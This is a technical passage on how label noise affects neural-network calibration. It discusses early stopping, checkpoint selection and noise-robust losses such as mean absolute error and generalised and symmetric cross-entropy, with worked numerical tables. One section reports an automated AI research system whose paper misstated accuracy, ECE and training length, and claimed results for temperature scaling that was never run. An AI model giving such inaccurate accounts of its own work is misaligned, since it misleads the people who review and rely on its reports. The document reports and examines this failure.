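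Olmin and Lindsten illustrate the contrast between accuracy and confidence with a small experiment. They trained two networks with cross-entropy and early stopping on 5,000 points from two concentric circles. One network was trained with correct labels and the other with 20% of the labels flipped. On 1,000 clean test points, accuracy was 99.2% with correct labels and 98.4% with noisy ones, but the network trained on noisy labels was clearly less confident. In theory, its confidence should not exceed 0.80.

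### When one class loses more labels than another

Even the first result can fail when the noise depends on the class. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and 40% of the A labels turn into B while all B labels stay correct. An input that belongs to A with probability 0.6 is labelled A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and B with probability 0.64. A network that minimises a strictly proper loss predicts B for this input with a confidence of 0.64, but is right only 40% of the time.

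| True probability of A | Recorded as A | Predicted class | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.57 | A | 0.57 | 0.95 | −0.38 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | B | 0.64 | 0.40 | +0.24 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | B | 0.88 | 0.80 | +0.08 |

Noise can therefore make a network overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. No single temperature corrects this, because the confidence should be higher in the first row and lower in the other two. The predicted class in the second row should also be different, and temperature scaling cannot change it.

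The network predicts A only when the true probability of A is above 0.83. In general, if a share α of the A labels turns into B and a share β of the B labels turns into A, with α + β below 1, the threshold is (0.5 − β)/(1 − α − β), which equals 0.5 only when α = β. The network predicts the less likely class only for ambiguous inputs, those whose true probability of A lies between 0.5 and the threshold. If every input belonged to one class with certainty, A would still be the most common recorded label for all A inputs, and the predicted classes would stay correct.

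Khan and Misri measured how much the kind of noise matters. They trained a logistic regression on word and letter-sequence frequencies, using the same corrupted labels as for Laya. With 40% symmetric noise, its accuracy fell by 19.5 points. It fell by 35.1 points when every wrong label was instead the answer most easily confused with the right one. They used the test items to help choose the confusable answers, which may exaggerate the difference a little.

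Under proposition 3.1, symmetric noise should not reduce accuracy, yet accuracy fell by 19.5 points. The proposition is about the noisy posterior, which a model reaches only with unlimited data and enough flexibility, whereas this classifier was linear and had only 2,818 examples.

### Why clean labels do not guarantee calibration

With clean labels, the risk minimiser of a strictly proper loss is g, which is calibrated. But training searches only the functions the model can represent, and the best of these may be miscalibrated. Błasiok and colleagues construct a case in which logistic regression gives miscalibrated predictions. It is a counterexample to a claim they quote from the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions because it minimises cross-entropy directly.

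Their example has two equally common classes and one input variable x. In class 0, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and in class 1 between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. Logistic regression must fit these steps with a smooth S-shaped curve, because its logit is a straight line in x. The line with the lowest cross-entropy has a slope of about 1.45 and passes through the origin.

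The resulting probabilities rise from 0.19 to 0.81 across the overlap, where the true value is always 0.5. When the model gives class 1 a probability between 0.5 and 0.81, it is right half the time, and when it gives more than 0.81, it is always right. A slope of zero would give 0.5 everywhere, which is perfectly calibrated, but minimising cross-entropy does not produce this model because its loss is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the fitted one.

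### A local test for calibration

The flaw in this example is easy to repair after training. Replacing every output between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.5, every lower one with 0 and every higher one with 1 would reduce the cross-entropy from 0.42 to 0.35. This replacement is a post-processing function, which changes the predicted probability without using anything else about the input.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for a strictly proper loss and two classes, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing function lowers its expected loss. To see why, consider all inputs for which the model outputs 0.8. If the label is 1 for 80% of them, no other single output for the group gives a lower average proper loss. If the label is 1 for only 70%, replacing 0.8 with 0.7 lowers the average of any strictly proper loss.

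The condition is local because it compares the model only with adjusted versions of itself. A model can satisfy it and still have a much higher loss than the clean posterior, as a model that always outputs 0.5 does. A decision tree meets the condition easily because training can assign any probability to each leaf. Training cannot adjust the probabilities from logistic regression as freely, because they must follow a sigmoid curve.

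Real models are at best nearly calibrated, and the earlier result about gentle adjustments applies to them. An adjustment is gentle if its size changes no faster than the prediction. For the squared loss on a yes-or-no outcome, the largest improvement a gentle adjustment can make is between smCE² and 2 × smCE, where smCE is the smooth calibration error. In the earlier example with 1,000 predictions, the smooth calibration error was 0.0155, so the largest possible improvement is between 0.0002 and 0.031. Replacing the three confidences with the actual accuracies is a gentle adjustment, and it lowers the squared error by 0.0025.

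For cross-entropy, a similar result holds if the post-processing adjusts the logits instead of the probabilities. It doesn't hold for adjustments to the probabilities because cross-entropy has no upper limit. If the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9 but a model outputs values extremely close to 0 and 1, its smooth calibration error is only about 0.05, yet post-processing could reduce its cross-entropy by a very large amount.

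Other work extends the condition to more than two classes. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) states the exact condition for the whole vector of probabilities. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove a version for the predicted class alone. The permitted adjustments raise or lower that class's probability depending on the model's confidence. They also show that a model is close to calibrated exactly when it is close to a local optimum under these adjustments.

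Temperature scaling is one such adjustment. If it clearly lowers the cross-entropy on held-out data, an easy improvement was still available after training. Even if changing the temperature does not help, a more flexible adjustment might.

### Why a deep network might pass the test

A deep network can represent many post-processing functions with a few additional layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect good training to find the easy improvements that logistic regression cannot express. They prove this for an idealised procedure that minimises the squared loss plus a penalty λ for each unit of complexity. If a gentle adjustment adds at most one unit, the resulting smooth calibration error is at most the square root of λ. For example, a penalty of 0.0001 would guarantee an error of at most 0.01. They have not proved that ordinary training behaves like this procedure, and they call the connection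 heuristic.

Experiments on language models provide some evidence that training with a proper loss improves calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues asked models each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning and used the largest group's share as the confidence. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The original and a version trained further on example answers were both trained with cross-entropy, and both were better calibrated than the third, whose last training stage used a loss that is not proper to reward preferred answers over rejected ones. The comparison covers only one family of models, and the last stage changed the training data as well as the loss, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

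The same experiments also show that a proper loss does not guarantee good calibration. Models trained only with cross-entropy were well calibrated when they answered mathematics problems immediately, but underconfident when they first reasoned step by step. The researchers attribute this to a model being unable to predict its answer before it reasons, which makes the adjustment that would calibrate it hard to learn, even though that adjustment would lower the loss.

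### Why image networks were overconfident in 2017

Guo and colleagues found calibration errors of 4 to 10 percentage points in most of the image and text classifiers they tested in 2017. The image networks of that time were typically overconfident. Deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors, as did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The researchers did not claim that these features caused the larger errors, but they described a plausible mechanism. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident.

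On new examples, this extra confidence is often wrong. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test cross-entropy rose, so the network was becoming more accurate but less well calibrated.

Błasiok and colleagues attribute this to the difference between training loss and test loss. Training brings a network close to a local optimum of the training loss, but calibration on new inputs requires a local optimum of the test loss. The older image networks fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so the two losses differed greatly. With massive datasets the two losses are nearly the same, which would explain why later networks are often well calibrated.

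Khan and Misri found that more training passes over a small dataset with clean labels increased the ECE. Training Laya on 143 examples for 54 passes instead of 4 raised its ECE from 6.7 to 20.6 points, while its accuracy rose from 74.3% to 76.2%, a difference that could be chance. With 564 examples and 20 passes, the ECE rose from 5.3 to 13.1 points. Laya is trained with its own calibration-aware loss, so these results do not show how plain cross-entropy would behave.

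Image networks were overconfident in 2017, but newer ones may not be. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that newer architectures, such as the Vision Transformer, were more accurate and better calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three even newer networks on ImageNet and found them underconfident.

| Network | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
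|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 81.8% | 3.8 points | 2.1 points |
| ConvNeXt, a more recent network | 86.2% | 9.4 points | 1.6 points |

Large datasets alone cannot explain the second row. A network at a local optimum of the test loss would be neither overconfident nor underconfident, yet scaling with a single temperature removes most of ConvNeXt's calibration error. Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but they list the architecture, the pretraining data and the training methods as possible causes. Some training methods alter the images or labels, so a network could be close to the optimum for the altered data and still be poorly calibrated on ordinary photographs.

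### Which labels the local optimum refers to

Wrong labels also change the distribution the loss depends on. If training on noisy labels reaches a local optimum of the expected loss, the network is calibrated for the recorded labels. For example, among predictions with a confidence of 0.43, the recorded label matches the predicted class 43% of the time.

This makes the underconfidence more general than the earlier propositions suggest, because the network no longer has to find the noisy posterior. Take any group of predictions with the same confidence and a true accuracy a. Under symmetric noise, the recorded label matches the prediction with probability

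(1 − ωK/(K − 1)) a + ω/(K − 1)

and a network at the local optimum states exactly this number. With ten classes and 40% noise, it states 0.27 for a group with an accuracy of 40%, 0.43 for 70% and 0.60 for 100%. A network that is much less accurate than the noisy posterior is thus underconfident in the same way.

Khan and Misri's results allow a rough check. The third column below estimates how often Laya's predictions would match labels as noisy as the training labels. The estimate uses the shares of labels the researchers actually changed (9%, 19% and 39%) and allows for the few wrong labels that match a wrong prediction by chance.

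| Symmetric noise | Accuracy on clean labels | Expected match with noisy labels | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 86.9% | 93.5% |
| 10% | 86.7% | about 79% | 82.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | about 68% | 71.2% |
| 40% | 78.1% | about 50% | 53.8% |

The mean confidence follows the expected match much more closely than the accuracy. In the noisy runs it is three or four points above the expected match, so Laya is slightly overconfident relative to the kind of labels it learned from and underconfident relative to the true ones. This gap may be due to chance, since the temperatures came from only about 280 examples. Those examples also had noisy labels, which may partly explain why the confidence follows the expected match.

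The local optimum applies to new examples with the same kind of noise, and a low training loss does not guarantee it. A large network can lower its training loss by memorising individual wrong labels, but this does not lower its loss on new examples. With 40% symmetric noise, many confidences above 0.60 on new inputs are a sign that training has pushed the network's confidence above the noisy posterior.

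## Memorised labels and when to stop training

With unlimited data, cross-entropy trains a flexible network to predict the noisy posterior. A real training set is finite and usually has only one label per image, which may be wrong. A large network can memorise these labels, pushing its training loss far below that of the noisy posterior. Memorisation happens mostly late in training, so the network's confidence on new inputs can be too low or too high, depending on when training ends.

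### Why training goes past the noisy posterior

Suppose a training set contains 100 similar, clear photographs of cats, and symmetric noise has changed 40 of their labels. Under cross-entropy, each example pushes up the logit of its recorded class by 1 minus that class's probability, and pushes down every other class's logit by that class's probability. At the start, the network gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, so the 60 correct labels push the cat logit up by 60 × 0.9 = 54, and the 40 wrong ones push it down by 40 × 0.1 = 4.

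As long as the network treats the photographs alike, the probability of "cat" rises until the pushes sum to zero, at 0.6, which is the noisy posterior for a clear photograph of a cat. Each correctly labelled photograph still has a push of 0.4 towards "cat", and each mislabelled one has a push of about 0.96 towards its wrong label. If the network can tell the photographs apart, for example by their backgrounds, it can fit each label separately, and the loss keeps falling until every photograph, including the 40 mislabelled ones, has a probability near 1 for its recorded label.

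### From underconfident to overconfident

Experiments usually show that networks learn the true classes before they memorise wrong labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) trained fully connected networks on data with 20% to 80% of the labels corrupted. After five epochs (passes through the training data), the networks predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled examples at a noise rate of 40%, and for 83% at a rate of 80%. After 200 epochs, they had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

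At 40% noise, the predictions after five epochs matched only 59% of the recorded labels, although well over 95% of the predictions were correct. A network whose average confidence equalled that 59% match rate would be underconfident by more than 35 percentage points on these examples.

Human labelling errors can show the same pattern. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) uses CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by paid online workers. On mislabelled images, the network's confidence in the true class rises first, and its confidence in the wrong recorded class overtakes it later in training.

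Networks do not always learn in this order, however. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks that learned modular arithmetic fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones. A three-layer network did something similar on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Both experiments used the whole training set for every update, whereas image networks normally learn from small batches.

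An experiment on CIFAR-100 tracked confidence and accuracy while a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, trained with cross-entropy and symmetric noise. Before the network began to fit the wrong labels, its confidence was far below its accuracy on the test images and on both correctly and incorrectly labelled training images. The gap was larger with 40% noise than with 20%. It peaked after about 21,000 updates, just as memorisation began.

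That gap exaggerates the underconfidence, although its direction is right, because the experiment measured confidence over all classes, as 1 minus the entropy divided by its maximum. For the blurred photograph in the running example, this measure gives the noisy posterior a confidence of 0.22, while the posterior's largest probability is 0.43.

By the end of training, the network was overconfident on the mislabelled training images and still underconfident on the correctly labelled ones. On the test images, mean confidence was close to accuracy, but this does not prove good calibration, because overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others. The two may have been close only because training ended while the network was shifting from underconfidence to overconfidence.

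### How large the error can become

For inputs like the blurred photograph, "cat" is the right answer 70% of the time. If the network keeps predicting "cat" while memorisation drives up its confidence, the calibration error first disappears and then returns with the opposite sign:

| State of the network | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the noisy posterior | 0.43 | 0.70 | −27 points | 27 points |
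| Partway to memorisation | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully memorised labels | 1.00 | 0.70 | +30 points | 30 points |

The loss, the data and the accuracy are the same in all three rows. Stopping training at the middle row would give the right confidence for this kind of input, but the confidence for other inputs may be correct at different points in training.

The last row follows a general rule that Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*. Complete memorisation raises the confidence to 1 everywhere, so the ECE equals 1 minus the accuracy. Their proof assumes an idealised training set that contains every possible input exactly once, and the result holds even for a loss that corrects for the noise with the exact noise matrix.

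In their idealised case, memorisation also reduces accuracy, because the network repeats a randomly drawn noisy label for each input. For inputs like the blurred photograph, it would predict "cat" 43% of the time, "dog" 21% of the time and a class that cannot be correct the rest of the time. It would be right in 0.433 × 0.7 + 0.211 × 0.3 = 37% of cases, which gives an ECE of 63 points instead of 30. How close a real network comes to this depends on how much a memorised label changes its predictions for similar new inputs.

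### A loss that seemed to resist memorisation

Olmin and Lindsten divide training into a convergent phase, in which the network approaches the risk minimiser, and a divergent phase, in which it overfits. They argue that a noise-robust loss changes the minimiser that the network approaches but does not prevent the divergent phase.

They tested this on MNIST by comparing cross-entropy with mean absolute error, a noise-robust loss equal to 2(1 − p), where p is the probability of the recorded label. The networks had one hidden layer of 500 units, and the training labels had symmetric noise at rates of 0, 30% and 50%. With cross-entropy, the networks fitted nearly all the training labels within 500 epochs, and their accuracy on clean test images fell as they memorised the wrong labels. With mean absolute error and random starting weights, test accuracy stayed high.

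Olmin and Lindsten then repeated the training with mean absolute error, but started from the weights that 500 epochs of cross-entropy had produced. These networks overfitted much like the ones trained only with cross-entropy, and their training loss was lower than that of the networks started from random weights. Memorising the wrong labels therefore gives a lower mean absolute error on the training data, but training from random weights had not reached that solution. Olmin and Lindsten conclude that the randomly started networks were stuck in local minima.

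The gradient suggests why. If p is the probability the network gives to the recorded label, the push towards that label is 2p(1 − p) under mean absolute error and 1 − p under cross-entropy. When p is 0.001, these are about 0.002 and 0.999. A mislabelled example that the network confidently assigns to its true class therefore has almost no influence under mean absolute error.

The experiment shows that the apparent resistance of mean absolute error to memorisation depends on the optimisation as well as the loss. Because the restarted networks had already memorised the labels, it does not show that mean absolute error would lead to memorisation from an ordinary start. The experiment measured accuracy but not how the confidences changed.

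### An automated study that missed the direction

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a study of label noise and calibration that an AI system designed, ran and wrote up. The system trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and noise rates of 10% to 50%. It used symmetric noise and class-dependent noise, in which each corrupted label is changed to the next class on the list. Its paper concludes that label noise makes networks overconfident, especially when the noise is class-dependent.

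The human team checked the paper against the code and the figures:

| | In the paper | According to the team |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy without noise | about 85% | about 75% |
| Highest ECE | 35 points | 23 or 24 points |
| Length of training | 100 epochs | 20 or 30 epochs |
| Temperature scaling | "limited improvements" | never run |

The team also confirmed that the code computed the ECE correctly. Both workshop reviewers rejected the paper, and one could not see how its results supported the claim of overconfidence.

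That claim is doubtful because ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and the paper leaves out the reliability diagrams that the system had generated. The team noted that under class-dependent noise, ECE rose up to a noise rate of 40% and then fell. Underconfidence would explain this pattern. At 40%, the noisy posterior for a clear image gives the true class a probability of 0.6, which is 40 points too low. At 50%, the true class and the next one are tied at 0.5, so the prediction is right about half the time and its confidence is about correct. With full memorisation, ECE would have kept rising as accuracy fell. Training for only 20 or 30 epochs also makes underconfidence more likely, but without the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, neither explanation is certain.

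### The case for early stopping

Early stopping ends training before the network has memorised many wrong labels, or restores a saved version from before that point. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, gave a theoretical reason why this works. They assume that the inputs form tight clusters, each belonging to a single class, and that a wide network with one hidden layer is trained with the squared loss. After a limited number of training steps, the network assigns every training example, and any new input close to a cluster's centre, to its true class. With two classes coded as −1 and 1, this holds even if a quarter of the labels in each cluster are wrong. To fit the wrong labels, the weights must move much further from their starting values, which takes many more steps.

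An experiment on MNIST matched the theory. After 200 epochs, a four-layer network had fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly, and its test accuracy had dropped. With early stopping, it predicted the true class for nearly all the training images even when half the labels were corrupted.

Both results concern accuracy. Under the theorem, an output is correct if it is closer to the code of the right class than to any other. Suppose labels are coded as −1 and 1, and a quarter of the labels in a cluster whose true label is 1 are wrong. The average label is then 0.5. A network that outputs 0.5 counts as correct, but this output corresponds to a probability of 0.75 for a class whose true probability is 1. Early stopping can therefore protect accuracy and still leave the network underconfident.

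### Large networks that gain nothing from stopping

More recent evidence suggests that early stopping may not always improve accuracy either. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images of the two animals and 1,400 photographs of cars, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small or shallow networks became less accurate on new images of cats and dogs as they memorised the car labels. Large, deep networks reached their best accuracy only after they had fitted all the car labels, and their accuracy fell little or not at all afterwards.

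The result held for five architectures trained with cross-entropy and randomly altered images, in most cases for 2,000 epochs. It also held when the share of randomly labelled images rose to 80%. But in those runs the images with random labels showed cars, and every cat and dog image kept its true label. The researchers also gave random labels to cat and dog images, again to 20% of the training images. About half of these labels were right by chance, so only about 10% of all labels were wrong. In these runs, some architectures trained with the squared loss lost accuracy late in training. The evidence for the result is therefore weaker when there is heavy noise within the classes the network has to distinguish.

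To show that such behaviour is possible in principle, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analyse a simpler model, a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. One component of the kernel, of strength μ₁, learns the rule that the correct labels share. Another, of strength μ⋆, makes it possible to fit individual random labels. If a share ε of the labels is random, early stopping improves accuracy only when

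μ₁/μ⋆ > 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

The threshold is 0.83 when 20% of the labels are random and 0.16 when 80% are, so more kernels benefit from stopping early when there is more noise. Below the threshold, accuracy improves for as long as training continues. The fully trained model at the threshold is more accurate than a model with any other kernel in the family, no matter when that model's training stops. Above the threshold, the benefit of stopping early can be small. For one kernel the researchers examined in detail, it was a few tenths of a percentage point over much of the range. They do not claim that deep networks learn this kind of representation, and they leave open what causes the networks' behaviour.

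None of this shows whether early stopping helps calibration. The experiments report test error and training loss, but not ECE or log loss on test images. The theory doesn't show it either, because multiplying all the model's scores by ten would make its probabilities far more extreme without changing its test error.

There is some reason to expect worse calibration. The training cross-entropy kept falling after the networks had classified every random label correctly. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová attribute this to growing margins, the distances between the scores and the decision boundary. If the margins also grow on new images, confidence rises while accuracy stays the same.

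### Which version of the network to keep

Practitioners usually save the network at regular intervals and keep the version, or checkpoint, that does best on the validation set. Which checkpoint they keep depends on the measure they use. For example, the test error of Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network fell while its test cross-entropy rose, so choosing by accuracy would give a later checkpoint than choosing by cross-entropy.

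The log loss, like the Brier score, has two parts. One is a calibration error, which an adjustment after training can remove, and the other depends on how well the network separates cases. *Rethinking Early Stopping* finds that the two parts usually reach their lowest values at different points in training, so the checkpoint with the lowest log loss is a compromise between them. The paper recommends fitting a temperature at every checkpoint and keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation log loss after scaling.

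The table shows how three measures can lead to three different choices. It describes an invented two-class problem with a correctly labelled validation set, in which half of the examples are easy and half are hard.

| Epoch | Accuracy, easy half | Accuracy, hard half | Overall accuracy | Mean confidence | Log loss | Log loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 67% | 80.0% | 0.65 | 0.516 | 0.444 |
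| 20 | 94% | 70% | 82.0% | 0.85 | **0.424** | 0.419 |
| 40 | 96% | 71% | 83.5% | 0.93 | 0.465 | **0.385** |
| 80 | 90% | 78% | **84.0%** | 0.99 | 0.759 | 0.426 |

Log loss without temperature scaling is lowest at epoch 20, mainly because confidence happens to be close to accuracy there. Accuracy is highest at epoch 80, but its half-point lead is no larger than the standard error of an accuracy measured on 5,000 examples. By then the network also separates easy cases from hard ones less well, and no temperature can restore that separation. Epoch 40 gives the best probabilities after scaling with a temperature of 2.

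*Rethinking Early Stopping* compares these measures on two image networks trained ten times on each of three datasets, for 300 epochs. After temperature scaling, checkpoints chosen by the scaled log loss had a lower test log loss than those chosen by the plain log loss. Accuracy was a less consistent guide. On tabular data, choosing by accuracy often gave a poor log loss even after scaling, while results on small datasets were less clear. These tests used the datasets' ordinary labels, so they don't show how much the method helps under heavy noise, but the reasoning still applies provided the validation labels are correct.

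For a network trained on noisy labels, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside validation examples with checked labels. The vision experiments in *Rethinking Early Stopping* used 10% of the training data for validation. If no clean labels are available, a log loss computed on noisy ones favours confidences near the noisy posterior, and the procedure needs the changes described later.
2. Save a checkpoint every epoch or every few epochs. For each one, record the accuracy, the signed gap, the log loss and the log loss after temperature scaling.
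3. Continue after the plain log loss starts to rise, since the rise may reflect only growing confidence. Stop when the scaled log loss has clearly stopped improving.
4. Keep the checkpoint with the lowest scaled log loss, together with its temperature. One would expect a temperature below 1 before memorisation and above 1 after it.
5. Measure the result on separate test examples with clean labels.

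If the application cannot rescale the probabilities after training, the plain log loss is the better stopping criterion, because users will see the full calibration error. The Brier score is more stable and is an alternative for those who do not want to fit a temperature at every checkpoint.

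## Training with losses built to resist label noise

Memorising wrong labels reduces accuracy, so researchers have designed losses that are less sensitive to them than cross-entropy is. The usual baselines are mean absolute error, generalised cross-entropy and symmetric cross-entropy. These losses often raise accuracy under label noise, but they also change the confidence that training pushes the model towards. For the blurred photograph in the running example, which has a 70% chance of showing a cat, cross-entropy leads to a confidence of 0.43. The other losses lead to values between 0.44 and 1.00, depending on their settings.

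### The symmetry condition

A loss is symmetric if summing its values over all possible labels gives the same total for every prediction. Mean absolute error is 2(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the recorded label. It is symmetric because the probabilities add up to one, so the total is always 2K − 2 for K classes, or 18 for ten. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, since with ten classes its total is 23 for a prediction that gives every class 0.1, and 41.5 for one that gives 0.91 to one class and 0.01 to each of the others.

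The condition matters because of how symmetric noise changes the expected loss. Inserting the formula for the noisy posterior gives, for any prediction at a given input,

loss on recorded labels = (1 − ωK/(K − 1)) × loss on true labels + ω/(K − 1) × sum of the loss over all labels

where the first two losses are expected values. If the loss is symmetric, the last term is a constant. The factor in front of the loss on true labels is positive as long as ω is below (K − 1)/K, so the same prediction minimises both losses. In the running example, the mean absolute error on recorded labels is 0.556 times the error on true labels, plus 0.8. A prediction of "cat" with probability 1 has an error of 0.60 on true labels and 1.13 on recorded ones. For "dog" the values are 1.40 and 1.58. The noise narrows the difference but keeps the order.

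With cross-entropy, the last term is lowest when all classes have the same probability, so it pulls the prediction towards a uniform guess. This makes classifiers trained with cross-entropy underconfident under symmetric noise. Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove that any loss splits, uniquely up to constants, into a symmetric part and a part that is the same for every label. For cross-entropy, the symmetric part is the average logit minus the logit of the recorded class. They call this part the multi-class unhinged loss.

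The formula also holds for averages over all inputs, so the best model within any family stays the best, even if the family contains only linear models. Cross-entropy, by contrast, is guaranteed to preserve accuracy under symmetric noise only if the model is flexible enough to represent the noisy posterior.

*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) compares symmetric losses with other losses on two-class problems with 1,000 training examples. In the noisiest setting, 65% of the examples labelled positive and 45% of those labelled negative were truly positive. On one dataset in this setting, a small network reached a balanced accuracy of 95.4% with the symmetric sigmoid loss and 80.2% with the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. With clean labels, the losses performed about equally well. Because the network was flexible,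 slower memorisation of the wrong labels under the sigmoid loss may explain part of the difference.

Other kinds of noise weaken the guarantee. If the noise rate varies between inputs, the best prediction for each input stays the same, but noisier inputs count less in the average loss. A model that cannot fit every input may therefore learn different predictions. Lemire Paquin and colleagues note that the known guarantees for varying and class-dependent noise require a classifier with zero loss on the true labels. With mean absolute error, this requires every input to belong to one class with certainty.

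The blurred photograph does not meet this requirement. Its most common recorded label is "dog" under the class-dependent noise described earlier, which turns 40% of the cat labels into "dog". A network trained with mean absolute error would then predict "dog" with a confidence of 1.00, although only 30% of such photographs show a dog.

### The confidence that each loss aims for

The expected mean absolute error on the recorded labels is 2(1 − Σ g̃_k f_k). The sum is an average of the label probabilities g̃_k, weighted by the predicted probabilities f_k. It is largest when all the weight is on the most probable class, so the risk minimiser gives the cat a probability of 1.00. It would do the same if the true probabilities were 0.51 for the cat and 0.49 for the dog.

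Generalised cross-entropy is a compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. Its formula is (1 − p^q)/q, with a setting q between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is half the mean absolute error. For values in between, minimising the expected loss means maximising Σ g̃_k f_k^q while the probabilities add up to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one class to another changes nothing, so g̃_k f_k^(q−1) must be equal for all classes. Solving for f gives

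f_k = g̃_k^(1/(1−q)) / Σ_j g̃_j^(1/(1−q))

With q = 0.5 the exponent is 2. The squared probabilities are 0.188 for the cat, 0.045 for the dog and 0.002 for each of the other eight classes. They add up to 0.248, so the cat gets 0.188/0.248 = 0.76. With q = 0.7 the exponent is 3.33 and the cat gets 0.91.

Temperature scaling also raises probabilities to a power and rescales them to add up to one, so the minimiser of generalised cross-entropy is the noisy posterior at a temperature of 1 − q. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, cross-entropy and generalised cross-entropy would give identical probabilities once a temperature had been fitted to each. Any difference that remains after this fitting must come from limited data, limited models or the course of training.

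Symmetric cross-entropy is α × cross-entropy + β × reverse cross-entropy. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the roles of the prediction and the label, which gives −Σ f_k ln y_k, where f_k is the predicted probability of class k and y_k is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. Since ln 0 is minus infinity, implementations replace it with a constant, usually −4. Every class except the recorded one then contributes 4f_k, so the reverse cross-entropy is 4(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the recorded class. This is twice the mean absolute error. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kurucu, Kumbasar and colleagues, 2025) gives the same relation for any constant. Despite its name, symmetric cross-entropy does not meet the symmetry condition, because it contains ordinary cross-entropy.

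Its minimiser has the form

f_k = α g̃_k / (λ − 4β g̃_k)

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In general λ has to be found numerically. For weights of α = 0.1 and β = 1.0 in the running example, λ is 1.779 and the cat gets 0.96. If the constant were −6, the value that Kurucu and colleagues use, the cat would get 0.97.

| Loss | Cat | Dog | Each of the other eight | Confidence minus accuracy |
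|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.044 | −27 points |
| Symmetric cross-entropy (6.0, 0.1) | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.044 | −26 points |
| Symmetric cross-entropy (0.1, 0.1) | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.008 | +6 points |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.0005 | +21 points |
| Symmetric cross-entropy (0.1, 1.0) | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.003 | +26 points |
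| Mean absolute error | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | +30 points |
| True probabilities | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | |

Little can therefore be inferred about a classifier's confidence from the name of its loss. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (Shitara and Ochiai, 2026) reports that the paper that introduced symmetric cross-entropy used weights of (0.1, 1.0) for CIFAR-10 and (6.0, 0.1) for CIFAR-100. In the running example, the first pair produces strong overconfidence, and the second produces almost the same underconfidence as cross-entropy.

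### Why a match at 0.70 is an accident

Symmetric cross-entropy with weights of (0.1, 0.1) gives the cat exactly the right confidence, and so does generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.43. Neither loss contains any information about the noise rate or the true probabilities, so the match disappears when either of them changes:

| Input and noise | True probability of cat | Generalised, q = 0.43 | Symmetric (0.1, 0.1) |
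|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph, 40% noise | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Same photograph, no noise | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Same photograph, 60% noise | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Clear photograph of a cat, 40% noise | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Cat 70%, other nine classes equally likely, 40% noise | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The last row has the same noise rate and the same true probability of cat as the first. Changing only how the remaining 30% is distributed is enough to make the classifier overconfident under both losses.

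The errors at 40% noise are still much smaller than those of cross-entropy, whose confidence is 27 points too low for the blurred photograph and 40 points too low for the clear one. A well-chosen setting can reduce the underconfidence, but choosing it requires the noise rate or some clean labels, and anyone with clean labels can get the same result from cross-entropy with a temperature of 0.57. Even where the top class matches, both losses assign too little probability to the dog, 0.20 and 0.14 instead of 0.30.

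### Immunity to noise and calibration

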